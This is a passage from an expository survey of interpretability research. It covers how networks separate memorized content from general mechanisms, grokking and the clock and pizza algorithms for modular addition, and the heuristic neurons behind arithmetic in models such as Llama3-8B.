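Most existing models were not trained in that way, so researchers have to separate the two kinds of content afterward. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this using the curvature of the loss, the error that training reduces. Moving the weights a small distance *d* away from a low point, in a direction *v*, raises the loss by about

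½ *d*² · *v*ᵀ*Hv*

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If *v*ᵀ*Hv* is large, the loss is sharply curved in that direction and a small change to the weights does a lot of damage.

Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, meaning that a small change to certain weights makes the model lose the answer. Merullo and colleagues argue that the directions used for memorization are nevertheless relatively flat when the curvature is averaged over many examples, because each memorized example is sharp in a different direction.

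If each of 1,000 memorized examples has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the other examples' directions, the average curvature in each of these directions is 100/1,000 = 0.1. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of just 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1, which is ten times higher. The directions used for memorization are therefore flat on average, although each is very sharp for one example.

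For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix *W* separately. It needs only two smaller matrices, averaged over a sample of text:

*A* = average of *aaᵀ*, *G* = average of *ggᵀ*

The vector *a* is the input to *W*, and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The eigenvectors *v*ⱼ of *A* are the patterns that make up the inputs, and their eigenvalues μⱼ measure how strongly each pattern occurs. The eigenvectors *u*ᵢ of *G* are directions in the output, with eigenvalues λᵢ that measure how much the loss depends on them. The weight matrix can then be written exactly as a sum:

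*W* = Σᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, with *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ

Each term detects one pattern in the input and writes along one direction in the output. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, which is high when the pattern is strong in ordinary text and the output direction has a large effect on the loss.

### Editing OLMo-2

Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They estimated *A* and *G* from about 20 million tokens. For two of the MLP's weight matrices in each of three late layers, they ranked the terms by curvature, kept the highest terms that together made up 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. The ranking doesn't require a list of memorized texts, although they used one to choose which layers to edit.

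A memorized passage counted as recited if the model, given 64 tokens of it, produced the next 48 exactly. The recitation rate fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent on these passages and from 99.9 to 16.1 percent on a separate set of famous quotations. An earlier method, which uses examples of memorized text to learn what to remove, did about as well on passages like those examples, but the model could still recite 60 percent of the quotations.

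The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. That adds about a quarter of a bit of uncertainty per token, a noticeable loss for a language model.

Curvature may not be essential. The researchers also tried removing the smallest components of the weight matrices using singular value decomposition, a standard method that ignores curvature. On the 7B model, this closely matched the K-FAC edit. The edited model recited 3.0 percent of the passages and 17.5 percent of the quotations, though it occasionally produced broken text. K-FAC did better on the quotations in a smaller model.

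The experiment on images is stronger evidence that two mechanisms coexist. The researchers trained an image classifier after giving random labels to 10 percent of the photographs. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label on 81.6 percent of these photographs and the true one on 10.5 percent. Afterward, it gave the random label on 3.5 percent and the true one on 66.5 percent. It had never been trained on the true labels of these photographs. It could already recognize what was in them, but the memorized labels had been overriding the correct answer. The edit also raised its accuracy on new photographs from 67.0 to 71.7 percent.

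### What the edit did to facts and arithmetic

The edited language model kept very different shares of its original scores on different tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% |

Facts fit the long-tail picture fairly well. The model did almost as well as before on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but lost 78 percent of its accuracy on company chief executives, which were among the rarest. Facts that appear often and in many contexts may end up in shared directions.

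The drop in math is harder to interpret. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. So the edit seems to have damaged calculation more than planning. This could be because the model had memorized its sums, but the example doesn't establish that.

Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorized arithmetic problems or arithmetic needs precise directions that few other tasks use. They write that the flat directions could contain "precise and sophisticated structure". Low average curvature can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that most text makes little use of a direction. The directions used by a perfect addition algorithm would also have low average curvature if the model ran it only on sums. General damage to the model may also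 hurt exact calculation more than other tasks, since an answer that is slightly off is wrong.

They don't claim to have erased the memorized text either. When they shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model recited 13 tokens on average before making a mistake, up from 7. They also expect further training to restore some of the memorized text.

### Which comes first in training

If stored cases and general mechanisms share a network, the order in which they develop could show how they are related. Morris and colleagues concluded from experiments on text that models begin to generalize only after they have filled their capacity to memorize, because they then have to save space by sharing information between examples. The results of several newer studies contradict this conclusion.

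Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an invented language with two million valid sentences, all equally likely. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly, but nothing about which sentences were in the training set, would need log₂(2,000,000) ≈ 20.9 bits to encode each sentence. An untrained model would need 35.4 bits. A model that encodes a training sentence in fewer than 20.9 bits must have stored something about that sentence.

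Early in training, the loss on training sentences and the loss on unseen sentences fell together toward 20.9 bits. Much later, the two larger models' loss dropped below 20.9 bits on training sentences and rose on unseen ones. The smallest model's loss stayed near 20.9 bits. Generalization came first here, but the grammar was simple, and the models went through the training set more than a hundred times with nothing to discourage memorization.

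Song and Ye give a reason why the order could differ between experiments. They treat learning as a race between storing the data and finding the rule, and measured the two speeds separately, on random labels and on a division task with a hidden regularity. The time needed to store the data depended mainly on *f*, the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

passes through the data ≈ 12 · e^(11*f*)

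By this formula, data that fill 5 percent of the capacity take about 21 passes to memorize, and data that fill half of it take about 3,100. So small networks learned the rule first, even when they had enough capacity to memorize every example. Large networks memorized the examples first and learned the rule later, if at all. This delay is known as grokking. The point where the two speeds cross only roughly predicted where the delay would begin.

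More data should also delay memorization, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this for a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates data by removing noise. The time before the model began to memorize grew in proportion to the number of training examples. With enough examples, it learned to produce valid new sequences before it began to memorize.

In real language models, memorization and generalization seem to develop side by side. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed 128 sequences through the training of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on sequences it would later memorize separated from the loss on similar ones within the first 1 percent of training. By step 10,000, the model could predict more than 80 percent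 of the tokens in the memorized sequences. Its score on a test of basic grammar leveled off at about the same time.

According to *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, they memorize specific text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through. They have more unused capacity before that, so spare capacity doesn't seem to determine when they memorize. Perhaps a model needs some knowledge of language before it can store a sentence efficiently. If so, the memorized text depends on general mechanisms, and an explanation of one would have to include the other.

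Eichin and colleagues also asked why a model memorizes some texts only after many copies in the training data and others after only a few. For texts with more than five copies, updates from the rest of the data tended to push the weights in the opposite direction, so the model kept forgetting the texts and needed repeated exposure. For memorized texts with few copies, the other updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions and did not undo the memorization. The details are uncertain because the method simulates the updates instead of recording them and leaves out the optimizer's momentum.

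Setting a very small number of weights to zero stopped the models from reciting these texts. In models of up to a billion parameters, switching off a single attention head was enough. This seems to conflict with the idea that each text has its own directions in the weights. But both may be true if the head helps to retrieve many different texts, so that disabling it leaves them stored but prevents the model from retrieving them.

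### Sudden switches between checkpoints

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often stop using general mechanisms they have learned. The researchers gave checkpoints of the OLMo3 models a few sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. Continuing the sequence gives 4, while doing the subtraction gives 8. The 32-billion-parameter model chose correctly on 81 percent of such problems after 2.17 trillion training tokens, on none after 2.19 trillion, and on about 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on standard benchmarks were steady over the same period.

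Similar jumps appeared in tests where the examples in the prompt reversed the usual labels, so the model had to call a positive film review negative. Averaging the weights of neighboring checkpoints reduced the jumps but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general circuits compete with shallow ones for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which dominate. They tested only behavior, so nobody has yet seen this competition in the weights. Continuing 1, 2, 3 with 4 also works on new sequences, so it isn't memorization in the strict sense. The test is better evidence that a network holds several general mechanisms whose relative influence can change.

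A researcher could correctly explain the subtraction mechanism at one checkpoint and still fail to predict what the model does after another 20 billion tokens of training. A good interpretability account has to explain both the mechanisms and what determines which one the model uses.

### How much of a behavior each part carries

Researchers can partly separate shared machinery from the rest, but the scores after the OLMo-2 edit don't directly show how much of a behavior depends on each. A model that kept 66 percent of its math score did not necessarily get the other 34 percent from stored cases, because a model fails a task that needs both kinds of machinery if either is missing. The sheep problem, for example, needed a general ability to set up the sum and a narrower one to calculate it. To estimate the shares, researchers would have to test the model on the same problems with each kind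 of component removed separately, and then with both removed.

Researchers would also have to find out whether either part is readable. A single stored fact is about as readable as anything in a network could be, but there may be an enormous number of them. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store at most 3.6 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights themselves at 16 bits each. Those 3.6 gigabytes would still equal several thousand books of plain text. If someone worked out how to extract the stored facts as a list, people could look things up in it, but it would not be a compact explanation.

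The hope for compact explanations therefore depends mostly on the shared machinery being simple, and high curvature doesn't show that it is. A short procedure used on every input would have high average curvature, but so would thousands of overlapping heuristics that each apply to a large share of inputs. The edit would keep both, so researchers would have to examine the components more closely to tell them apart.

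## An algorithm recovered from a small network: modular addition

Researchers have written down the procedure that one kind of small network uses to do modular addition. In modular addition, counting starts again after a fixed number, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. If their account is right, it refutes the strong ceiling, the claim that no behavior of a network has a compact explanation.

### A delay before generalization

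In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number was a separate token whose vector the network had to learn, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Training also used strong *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up.

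The network quickly got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This is *grokking*, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. The long gap is essential to the definition, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against using the word for every late improvement in a test score.

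### Adding by rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found treats each number as an angle on a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. Here *p* is 113 and the frequency *k* is a whole number. With *k* = 1 the numbers go once around the circle in order, and with *k* = 2 they go around twice. For each frequency, the network does the following:

1. The token vectors supply cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
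2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer *c*:
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The score of *c* is the sum of these cosines over the frequencies the network uses:

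score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*. So the correct remainder always gets the top score. The algorithm needs no separate division step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

Take *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

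| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1.00 and the best wrong answers score 0.62. With both frequencies, the right answer scores 2.00 and the best wrong answers 0.40, because the waves peak together only at the right answer. Extra frequencies matter much more when *p* is 113, because a single frequency then gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, which a little noise could push past the right one. The trained network used five frequencies, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5.00 and the best wrong one 2.59.

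### Evidence from weights and ablations

A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the table of token vectors, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the answer scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies. These weights used just ten directions in the neurons' activations, and the activity along each one closely followed the sine or cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), which explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance.

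The network has about 227,000 weights and produces 1.4 million scores, one for each pair of inputs and candidate answer. The score formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, accounted for 95 percent of the variance in those scores.

A pattern can fit well without affecting the network's output, so the researchers also intervened. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas, which raised the loss by only 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged.

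Some of the replacements had a lower loss than the original network, which is slightly awkward because it means they leave out something the network does. The missing part seems to be mostly noise that hurt performance a little, but anyone who wanted to predict the network's exact scores would still have to account for it.

### What happens during the delay

Once they knew which frequencies the final network used, Nanda and colleagues could go back and look for them at earlier points in training. They used two measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the rotation algorithm takes shape. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Training had three phases:

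- **Memorization**, up to pass 1,400. The network fitted the training pairs without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, from 1,400 to 9,400. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary test loss stayed flat.
- **Cleanup**, from 9,400 to 14,000. The total size of the weights dropped sharply, and so did the test loss.

The general mechanism therefore formed well before the jump in test accuracy. Memorization still interfered on new pairs and hid the mechanism's effect, much as random labels had hidden correct ones in the image classifier that Merullo and colleagues edited. Weight decay then favored the rotation algorithm over memorization because it fits the training pairs with smaller weights.

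Later studies disagree about how much of the algorithm exists during the delay. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted the waves' phases, or offsets along the number axis, from networks that scored only 0.40 percent. Idealized networks built from these phases scored 95.8 percent, and the paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. Because the researchers supplied the idealized form, the result shows that the weights held useful information, but not that the original networks could use it. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) instead describes the delay as a search for the right subspace, a small set of directions in which the solution lies. In its experiments, working out the subspace before training and starting networks close to it cut the median time to grokking from 64,050 steps to 150.

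These accounts may both be right if a network has traces of the right waves early on but must still find the directions where they work cleanly. Either way, the second experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, because researchers who knew where training would end up could skip nearly all of the delay.

### The pizza algorithm

Nanda and colleagues' account didn't fit some networks that Zhong, Liu and colleagues found the same year, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They called the rotation algorithm the *clock* and trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally. Such attention can add the two numbers' vectors but can't multiply them, and the clock needs products such as cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*).

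These networks seemed to start from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. By the rules for adding sines and cosines, the midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front changes the midpoint's distance from the center, and can flip it to the opposite side. So all pairs with the same answer lie along one line through the center, and the network only has to find which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint is in. It can do that with absolute values, which ReLU neurons easily supply, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The resulting score is

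|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The *pizza* algorithm has a weakness that the clock does not. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 percent, and with three circles it was 91.4 percent. A network with ordinary attention reached 100 percent with three. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in scores from single circles, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent.

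The pizza algorithm is as short as the clock algorithm, so it doesn't support the strong ceiling. But it does show that a particular network may not use a given algorithm for a task, even if that algorithm is correct and readable. A more troubling result for interpretability is that only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged their number vectors in circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 percent. Others formed lines or twisted curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. Their cutoff for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used slightly messy circles.

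### Attempts at a single account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several small remainders can determine a larger number. For example, 10 is the only number between 0 and 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency gives high scores to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer scores high for every frequency.

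Nanda and colleagues had modeled the neurons with products of waves, but McCracken and colleagues found that the input to a first-layer neuron is nearly always just a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* at the same frequency. They trained networks with one to four layers under many settings, and replacing neurons with fitted waves mostly left accuracy intact. In deeper transformers, fitting the later layers also required products.

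Their theorem on the number of frequencies is useful for judging how compact the explanation is. If a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random, the right answer beats every rival by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, whenever

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Here *n* is the modulus. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, four frequencies are enough for *n* = 113, and twelve are enough for a modulus ten thousand times as large. The table of answers for that larger modulus would be a hundred million times as large. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of *n*, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned token vectors. Those networks used every available frequency, and the researchers don't know why.

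In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of networks and reexamined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. The inputs to its first-layer neurons formed the same flat disc as in a pizza network. The paper concludes that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But it mainly examines the neurons' inputs, whereas Zhong and colleagues had relied on the answer scores and their gradients. Two networks can have similar inputs to their neurons and still produce their scores differently, so the distinction between clock and pizza networks may still hold.

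He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give the most complete account, though for a simpler network with two layers and no attention. Each of its 512 neurons had one frequency, and the phase of its output wave was twice the phase of its input wave. A single neuron gives a noisy vote, but with phases spread evenly around the circle, most of the noise cancels. For an idealized version that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, they proved that the score of answer *j* for inputs *x* and *y* is proportional to

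−1 + (*p*/2)·[*x* + *y* = *j*] + (*p*/4)·([2*x* = *j*] + [2*y* = *j*])

Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo *p* and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the right answer and also specifies the network's most likely mistakes, 2*x* and 2*y*.

The cancellation depends on the part of the neuron's response that is the same for positive and negative inputs. To check this, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with |*x*| or *x*², but with *x* or *x*³, which have no such part, it fell to about 4 percent, roughly chance for *p* = 23. This pattern would be unexpected if the network had stored a table of sums.

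They also explain which frequency each neuron ends up with. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, and the one that starts out strong and well aligned grows fastest. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network that can represent a solution with waves won't necessarily learn it in training, and tries to derive the choice of waves from statistics of the training data.

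The question of which algorithm a network runs may not always have a single right answer. Sun and Toneva cite a result that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026). They propose asking instead whether two networks share an algorithm, which they estimate by comparing the networks' internal representations. Their method distinguished sorting from counting in transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list is a permutation. For modular addition, researchers agree about the waves and disagree mostly about how finely to classify the ways networks combine them.

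### From a fixed kernel to learned features

Grokking also bears on whether a network's measure of similarity comes from its architecture or from learning. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network first fits the data by lazy training, with its initial features almost unchanged, and learns useful features only later. They expect generalization to lag behind fitting when the initial features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalize eventually but not immediately. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the later phase as a slow drift toward smaller weights during which the network still fits the training data exactly.

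Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a fixed kernel that treats all the numbers alike before training can't generalize well on modular addition without seeing at least some constant fraction of all possible pairs, however large *p* is. Networks with suitably limited weights need a fraction that shrinks toward zero as *p* grows. In their experiments, a network's kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, and then changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights could remove the delay between fitting the training pairs and generalizing. The theorem is about growing *p*, so it doesn't by itself prove that a fixed kernel must fail with 30 percent of the pairs at *p* = 113.

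Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, separated feature learning from everything else by getting a kernel machine to grok. One of their kernels was

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = (*x*ᵀ*Mx*′)²

where the matrix *M* determines which inputs count as similar. They fitted the training pairs exactly, measured which input directions most affected the output, updated *M* accordingly, and repeated the process. The training error was zero in every round. For about eight rounds the test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss hardly moved, and then accuracy rose quickly to 100 percent. Meanwhile *M* had gradually developed stripes, so that its entry for a pair of numbers depended only on their sum or only on their difference. Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that a kernel machine with such a matrix carries out the same Fourier algorithm as the neural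 networks.

### Is this interpolation?

A proponent of direct fit could object that all the test pairs lie among the training pairs. On a 113 × 113 grid with 30 percent of the squares filled in at random, every empty square has filled ones nearby. If this counts as dense coverage, all the test pairs were inside the interpolation zone.

But the network receives the numbers as unrelated tokens, not as positions on a grid. The training pairs most similar to (5, 4) are those that share one number with it in the same position. There are about 67 of them, and all have a different answer, because changing one number always changes the sum. Averaging over these nearest neighbors would favor only wrong answers. The test pairs are also outside the convex hull of the training pairs, because when each pair is written as a list of zeros with a one for each number, no pair is a weighted average of others.

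Dense coverage without the right features was not enough for a network that He and colleagues trained on 75 percent of the pairs. After memorizing those pairs, the network was also right on their mirror images, such as (4, 5) when it had seen (5, 4), because it adds the two numbers' vectors and so gets the same input in either order. It failed completely on pairs it had not seen in either order.

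Once a network has arranged the numbers on circles, sums that are close in angle get similar scores, and someone could reasonably call that interpolation. The kernel machine of Mallinar and colleagues is an even clearer case, since its prediction is a weighted sum over training examples. In both, the learned representation contains the rule for addition. So even if step 1 of the direct-fit argument is true here, step 3 is false, because the network would then both interpolate and have a compact explanation.

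### Whether the network uses the rule

Hasson and colleagues called readable structure a byproduct that a network doesn't "use" to extrapolate. This network does use its waves in the causal sense. The waves meet the first two of Harding's criteria, since they carry the relevant information and removing them hurts performance. The third criterion involves patching in false information. Nanda and colleagues came close to testing it when they restricted the neurons to their sine and cosine terms for the sum, which lowered the loss by 77 percent. A direct test would replace the waves with those for a sum one higher and check whether the answer goes up by one.

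This network can't be tested on numbers outside its training range, because its 113 tokens are all the numbers it has. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) set a harder test. They trained transformers on some rules of the form *ax* + *by* modulo *p* and gave them examples of rules with other values of *a* and *b*. Models trained on enough rules could apply the new ones. Deeper models lost this ability with more training, so training doesn't necessarily end with a general mechanism.

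*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a move from rote memorization to "principled understanding". That seems fair for the sums the network can take as input, but a person who understood the principle could also add modulo 114, and the network can't.

### Why this case was favorable

Modular addition has an exact one-line rule, and mathematicians already knew that waves suit it. Hasson and colleagues could say that, as with their sine curves, the experimenters supplied the structure. The training data contained only tokens and sums, so the network still had to find the waves, but waves are an unusually good solution to this task.

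The network was also tiny, with a single task and so few inputs that the researchers could test them all. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say it would have to be automated to work on larger models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes a general addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, but such a circuit is a reason to trust the model's new answers only as long as the model keeps using it.

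Strong weight decay also helped, because it removed memorized material that would have made the weights harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization, though *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds grokking without weight decay in a simpler statistical model. In a language model, however, removing memorized material would also remove rare facts that the model needs.

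## How language models do arithmetic

The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied learned only modular addition, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, in weights that also store facts and finish sentences. Several groups have studied what a language model computes when it answers a sum without writing out steps. Arithmetic suits this work because a model could follow a procedure, use a set of cues or look up answers in a table, and each method would imply a different pattern in which parts of the model matter for which problems.

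### The circuit for 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues examined four models that nobody had fine-tuned on arithmetic: Llama3-8B, its larger relative Llama3-70B, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Llama3-8B receives "226 – 68 =" as four tokens and should produce 158 as the fifth. To find the parts involved, the researchers used activation patching. They replaced the output of one attention head or one MLP, at one token position, with its value on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured the effect on the probabilities of the two answers, *r* = 158 and *r′* = 38:

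*E* = ½ [ (P\*(*r′*) − P(*r′*)) / P(*r′*) + (P(*r*) − P\*(*r*)) / P\*(*r*) ]

P is the probability before the replacement and P\* the probability after it. *E* is large when the replacement makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely.

The route through the model is simple. The first MLP adds numerical information at each number's own position. One of its neurons responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. Three attention heads, in layers 2, 15 and 16, copy the operator, the second number and the first number to the "=" position. The MLPs in the second half of the model then compute the answer there. A trained classifier could read the answer accurately from the activations only at that position and only from layer 16 onward.

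This circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Subtraction needed only 6 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, while multiplication needed 20. But the circuit kept every MLP, and the MLPs hold most of the model's weights, so the score alone is weak evidence of how compact an explanation could be. The researchers therefore ranked the individual neurons in the later layers. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent), or 3,200 in total, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Roughly 45 percent of each operation's important neurons were specific to that operation.

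### Neurons as keys and values

To interpret these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues treated each one as a *key-value memory*, an idea they took from a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues. The neuron's input pattern is its key, and its output vector is its value:

MLP output = Σₙ (activation of neuron *n*) × (value vector of neuron *n*)

Geva and colleagues had found keys that match topics or short phrases, with values that favor suitable next words. In arithmetic, the keys match patterns in the numbers. The word "memory" is a little misleading here, because one key can match thousands of problems. These are some of the neurons in Llama3-8B:

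| Operation | What activates the neuron | Answers its value vector favors |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sums between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Addition | Sums with 6 as the tens digit | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Subtraction | Two equal numbers | 0 |
| Subtraction | Answers divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576 |

Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and many of these pass information to later layers instead of favoring particular answers.

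The researchers sorted the patterns into five types: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal numbers and, for division, small sets of unrelated results. A program compared the problems that most activated each neuron with those that fit each pattern, and counted an overlap of at least 60 percent as a match. It matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one pattern.

A match is stronger evidence when the pattern is narrow. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap with that pattern by about 50 percent by chance. For a narrow pattern such as "the answer ends in 64", the chance overlap is around 1 percent, so a 60 percent match is strong evidence.

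### How weak cues pick out one answer

None of these neurons singles out 158. Suppose, with invented strengths, that five cues apply to 226 − 68 and that each adds 1 to the score of every answer that fits it:

| Cue | 158 | 152 | 168 | 148 | 159 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
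| Leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all five cues, but its score is just 1 higher than that of 152. A language model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so a lead of 1 makes 158 about *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely as 152. If five neurons carried each cue, the lead would be 5, and 158 would be about 148 times as likely. Many small boosts can therefore produce a confident answer. But if the neurons for the last digit fail to respond, 158 and 152 are tied, and the model may give the wrong answer.

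The rotation algorithm for modular addition works in a similar way, because each of its waves gives many answers a high score and only the right answer scores high on all of them. But one short formula generates all those waves, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found no formula behind the cues in Llama3-8B, which they called a "bag of heuristics".

### Switching off the cues

The researchers ran two ablation experiments to check that the cues produce the answers. In the first, they switched off all the neurons for one cue and tested the model on 100 problems the cue applied to and 100 it didn't apply to. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on the problems the cue applied to, and by less on the others.

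In the second experiment, the researchers used the numbers in each problem to work out which cues should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those cues. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons for other cues. This result is the more convincing one because the researchers could tell which neurons a problem depended on without looking at the model's activity on that problem. If the model had stored its answers one by one, there would be no reason to expect whole families of problems to depend on the same neurons.

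Of the other three models, Llama3-70B gave the most similar results. Its ablation effects were stronger than those in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and it answered 99 percent of subtractions correctly. So a model can be very accurate on these problems and still appear to solve them with a bag of heuristics.

In Pythia, the cues accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. In grokking, a new mechanism replaces an earlier one, but there was no sign of that here. Even at the end of training, Pythia got only 30 percent of additions and 4 percent of subtractions right, so a competent model may not learn arithmetic this way.

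### Numbers on a helix

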